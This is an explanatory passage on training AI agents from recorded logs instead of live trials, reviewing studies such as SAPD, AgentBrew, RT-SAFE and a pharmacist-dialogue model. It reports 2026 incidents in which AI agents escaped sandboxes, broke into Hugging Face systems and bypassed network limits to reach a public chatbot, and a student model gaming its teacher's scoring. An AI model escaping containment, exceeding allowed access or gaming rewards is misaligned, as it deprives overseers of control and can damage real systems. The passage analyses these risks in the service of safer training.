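But the demonstrations also influence what the agent tries later. Guan and colleagues counted actions in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Exploratory actions, such as turning to the next page of results or going back, made up only 0.1% of the human experts' actions. An agent fine-tuned on expert sessions never explored. Three agents with additional reinforcement learning still explored in only 0.1% to 1% of their actions, so they often chose a worse product than they could have found.

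Guan and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o, explore a simulated shop while keeping a record of dead ends. They fine-tuned an agent on these longer sessions, then trained it to recognise when exploring helps. They report that task success improved by about 10% to 15% on average over several benchmarks. Exploring a simulated shop is harmless, but an agent connected to real systems may do damage when it looks for alternatives.

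### Training and testing incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during internal testing. OpenAI had run them without the usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also paused higher-risk training environments.

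The incident on 20 September happened during training, when an OpenAI agent got past the network limits of its environment and reached a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said that the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, but a penalty comes only after the action, as it did with the cleaning robot's short circuit.

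OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the company will keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until it considers its safeguards adequate.

Learning from logs could replace live trials like those in the September run. But it would not have prevented the July incident, because developers have to let an agent act to find out what it can do, however they trained it.

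### Training without executing any actions

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPD*, trained an agent on recorded sessions without executing a single new action. They used a small language model as the student and a model twice its size as the teacher:

1. They cut each recorded session into decision points. Each contains the task and everything that had happened so far.
2. At each decision point, the student writes eight possible responses, each with an action. Nobody executes them.
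3. The teacher scores each action by ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. Training makes actions with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The full method also uses the teacher's judgement of individual tokens and penalises repeated actions and formatting errors.

Suppose the student gives "open the fridge" a probability of 10% and "go to the sink" 20%, while the teacher gives them 40% and 5%. The scores are 1.39 and −1.39. Now suppose the recorded history makes both of the teacher's probabilities ten times too low. Both scores fall by 2.3, but so does their average, so training still favours opening the fridge by the same amount. An error that affected one action more than the other would not cancel out.

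These are the success rates for household tasks in a text-based simulation and for WebShop, and the accuracy on questions that require searching:

| Training of the student | Household | Shopping | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90.6% | 51.6% | 37.0% |
| Live reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% | 37.7% |
| SAPD, fine-tuned teacher | 96.6% | 59.4% | 38.8% |
| SAPD, teacher trained by live reinforcement learning | 69.3% | 53.4% | 41.3% |

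With the fine-tuned teacher, SAPD did better than live reinforcement learning on all three benchmarks, though the difference in shopping may be due to chance because each evaluation round had only 128 sessions. The teacher trained live had a higher success rate in shopping than the fine-tuned teacher (64.8% against 59.7%), but its student did worse than the fine-tuned teacher's student. Diao and colleagues attribute this to the recorded sessions, which resembled the fine-tuned teacher's behaviour, so the other teacher had to judge less familiar situations. Using a teacher trained live also does not avoid live trials, since they were needed to train the teacher.

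A student can exploit weaknesses in the teacher's scoring, for example by repeating an action that scores well but achieves nothing. Removing the penalties for such behaviour lowered the success rate on household tasks from 69.3% to 62.0% with the live-trained teacher. As with cloning, the student learns only from decision points in sessions it did not run, and Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot make up for situations missing from the logs.

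### Forgetting

Diao and colleagues also trained one agent on shopping, then household tasks, then questions, and tested it on all three after each stage. They compared SAPD with fine-tuning:

| After training on | Method | Shopping | Household | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | SAPD | 52.3% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| | Fine-tuning | 51.6% | 15.3% | 16.9% |
| Household tasks | SAPD | 57.0% | 96.1% | 13.9% |
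| | Fine-tuning | 22.7% | 92.2% | 10.2% |
| Questions | SAPD | 50.8% | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| | Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 7.8% | 37.2% |

The agent learned the newest task about equally well with both methods, but fine-tuning erased almost all of its skill at the earlier ones. After fine-tuning, it was worse at household tasks than before it had trained on them.

Earlier studies cited by Diao and colleagues found that live reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than fine-tuning. SAPD has a similar advantage without a live environment, which suggests that contact with the environment is not the main reason. Live reinforcement learning and SAPD both train a model on responses it wrote itself, whereas fine-tuning pushes it towards text it might rarely produce, which may change more of what it had learned. The evidence comes from one small model and one order of tasks. The comparison also leaves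 out the obvious remedy of keeping the old logs and mixing them into later training.

The results are less encouraging about generalisation to new tasks. Learning household tasks slightly improved SAPD's performance on shopping tasks, perhaps because both use the same output format, but lowered its accuracy in answering questions, which it had not yet been trained to do.

### Logs from an agent's own exploration

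Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, let an agent produce its own log. They wanted it to learn three real applications: GitHub for sharing code, Notion for documents, and the database PostgreSQL. Such applications come without practice tasks or a program that checks whether an agent has succeeded. The method has four steps:

1. An agent with no special training looks around the application, proposes tasks that fit what it finds, and attempts them. This gave about 8,500 sessions.
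2. Most attempts fail, so a language model reads the commands and responses and writes a new instruction that describes what each session actually achieved.
3. Each action receives a weight according to how much it helps a language model predict the new instruction.
4. The agent trains on the new instructions, and actions with larger weights count more.

Suppose the agent had to label and close all old issues in a project but only created the label. The new instruction is "create the label". Its log-probability rises from −60 to −55 when the agent lists the existing labels, stays there after a failed command, and rises to −20 when the agent creates the label. The gains are 5, 0 and 35. AgentBrew scales them to a maximum of 2, which gives weights of 0.29, 0 and 2, so the failed command has no effect on training.

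The average share of test tasks completed rose from 9.5% to 18.2%, compared with 10.3% for ordinary fine-tuning on the collected sessions and 12.3% for fine-tuning only on the sessions that a language model judged successful. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 28, 28 and 21 tasks. If those were the sizes, the agent went from completing 7 of the 77 tasks to completing 15, and the best alternative trained on these sessions completed 9. The result is promising but rests on few tasks.

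Training was offline, but the log came from a model that could complete only about one test task in ten, not from a careful expert, and the model's commands acted on real applications. Lyu and colleagues mention irreversible side effects as one reason to avoid repeated live training. AgentBrew moves that risk to the collection of the log. If one session in 1,000 destroyed something valuable, 8,500 sessions would cause eight or nine such losses before training began.

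Concentrating the risk there still has advantages. The developers know in advance how many sessions they need and can run them in disposable accounts. They can also reuse the log. A smaller model that trained on it went from 8.7% to 20.2% without exploring the applications itself.

However, rewriting the instructions can hide accidents. If the agent deletes a table while trying to tidy a database, the new instruction may be "delete the table", and the deletion gets a high weight. The deletion is a correct example of how to follow the new instruction, but the training data no longer show that it was a mistake.

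*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) also used agents' own sessions but gave the learned policy much less to decide. The language model stays unchanged, and a separate controller chooses the model's next type of step from seven options, such as retrieving information, checking a result or submitting the answer. A log can cover seven options far more easily than all possible messages. The average score rose by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted retail benchmark, but the test had only 20 tasks and used the same scoring procedure as training. Yi and Song state that the controller cannot directly learn strategies missing from its log. The controller also doesn't choose the wording of a command, so the language model can still write a harmful one.

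### Learning from pharmacists' conversations

In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to teach a model which question to ask next and when to stop, using a log of 2,000 real conversations in which pharmacists asked patients about their symptoms. No untrained agent had to talk to patients to produce this log.

The rest of each conversation provides the reward. At every turn, a language model lists the important facts that the pharmacist went on to collect. A question scores 1 if it targets one of these facts precisely, 0.5 if it is only relevant, and 0 otherwise. The decision to continue or stop scores 1 if it matches the pharmacist's and 0 if it does not. Apart from a term for format and length, the reward is

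decision score × (1 + β · question score)

where β sets the importance of the question. Even an excellent question therefore earns nothing if the pharmacist already had enough information.

In tests of a model with 7 billion parameters, training raised the share of precise questions from 13% to 41%. The model also stopped when it should have 93% of the time, up from 16%. Plain fine-tuning reached 8% and 74%, respectively. But the trained model also stopped 6% of the time when the pharmacist still had something to ask, up from 2% before training. If such errors are independent, a conversation that needs four more questions would end too early about 22% of the time.

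These figures measure agreement with the pharmacists, not whether patients received the right medicine. A language model graded the questions in both training and testing, so the learner may have partly adapted to what that model scores highly.

Wei and colleagues at Alibaba then trained a larger model on more than 100 times as much data and put it into a live service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. In a four-week test, the model collected complete information in 93% of cases. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in historical data from a service with human staff. That comparison was not randomised, and a purchase is weak evidence of a patient's health.

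The model also inherited the pharmacists' preference for short conversations, which usually ended within three to five turns. Wei and colleagues consider this preference a bias and suggest penalising any conversation that ends without an essential safety question, such as one about allergies, even if the pharmacist left it out.

### Adding the learner's own attempts

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data limits what agents can learn, and that agents will have to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. The pharmacists' short conversations and the shoppers who never turned a page are small examples of such limits. The learner's own attempts can also play a more modest role by adding to the expert's data, as in DAgger.

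*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without such attempts. An agent has to walk through a simulated city without hitting pedestrians, vehicles or obstacles. The expert was a hand-written planning program that could read the pedestrians' speeds directly from the simulator, while the learner had only camera images and text. Xu and colleagues first trained a policy on 105 expert episodes with a combination of IQL and CQL. They then let this policy act for 120 episodes, added all of them, including the failures, to the log, and trained a new policy on the combined log.

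| Method | Reached the destination | Collisions per 100 metres | Vehicle collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.31 |
| Cloning, always the likeliest action | 34.4% | 13.3 | 0.25 |
| Cloning, actions drawn at random from the policy | 87.5% | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| Offline learning, expert episodes | 78.1% | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| Offline learning, expert and own episodes | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0.12 |

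Adding the agent's own episodes improved both success and safety. But the test had only 16 tasks, each run twice, so the rise from 78.1% to 87.5% amounts to three more successful runs out of 32. The fall in collisions is larger, though collisions with vehicles were no rarer than under the better version of cloning. (The other version sometimes waited at crossings indefinitely because it rated waiting slightly above walking.)

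Xu and colleagues suggest that the new episodes helped by showing situations the expert rarely encountered, but there are at least two other possible reasons. The new episodes roughly doubled the amount of data, and they did not compare the result with training on an equally large log from the expert alone. The expert's knowledge of pedestrian speeds was also a hidden confounder, which is absent from the learner's own episodes.

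The policy that collected the extra data averaged 2.8 collisions per episode on the test maps. At that rate, 120 episodes on a real street would involve about 340 collisions, including about 26 with vehicles.

Live experience does not always help more than expert data. Reinforcement learning hardly increased exploration in WebShop and did worse than plain fine-tuning on household tasks in the experiment by Diao and colleagues.

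### Between logs and live trials

Developers can also let an agent act without giving it access to live systems. Each way of doing this leaves something untested:

| Training environment | Effect of an action | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded histories, as in SAPD | None | All consequences of new actions |
| Recorded responses | Returns a stored answer | Requests without a stored answer, and lasting changes to the system |
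| Simulated tools | Changes an imitation of the software | Whatever the imitation gets wrong |
| Isolated environment | Changes a sealed-off copy of the real software | Live users, outside services, and whether the isolation holds |

An agent meant to use only recorded responses can still look for information elsewhere. In the September training run, OpenAI intended the agent to search only stored web pages, but when the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent looked for other ways to get an answer.

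Simulated tools are safer to experiment with, but the skills may not transfer to real ones. Lyu and colleagues compared their smaller agent, trained on real logs, with an agent of the same size trained by live reinforcement learning in artificial environments. In the real applications, the agent trained on logs completed 20.2% of tasks, while the other completed 10.3%, barely more than the 8.7% of an untrained model.

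A simulator can also leave out the passage of time. Xu and colleagues ran eight commercial and open models on difficult routes in two versions of their simulated city, one that paused while the model computed its next action and one that kept moving. The models reached their destination about equally often, in 91.3% and 94.1% of episodes. But average collisions rose from 3.3 per episode in the paused city to 40.7 in the moving one, where about 84% of them happened while the model was still computing. The safest model in the paused city was not the safest in the moving one, so a developer who tested only the paused version could have chosen the wrong model.

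Isolated environments come closest to real use, but developers have to keep them sealed. After the July incident, OpenAI reduced the connections to its training and testing environments but kept some to services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's own test agents then found weaknesses in almost all of these services. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

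A model trained without internet access, even in perfect isolation, first acts on the live internet after training. Its developers then face the same problem as engineers who put an offline policy in control of a plant, and they can hand over control in similar stages.
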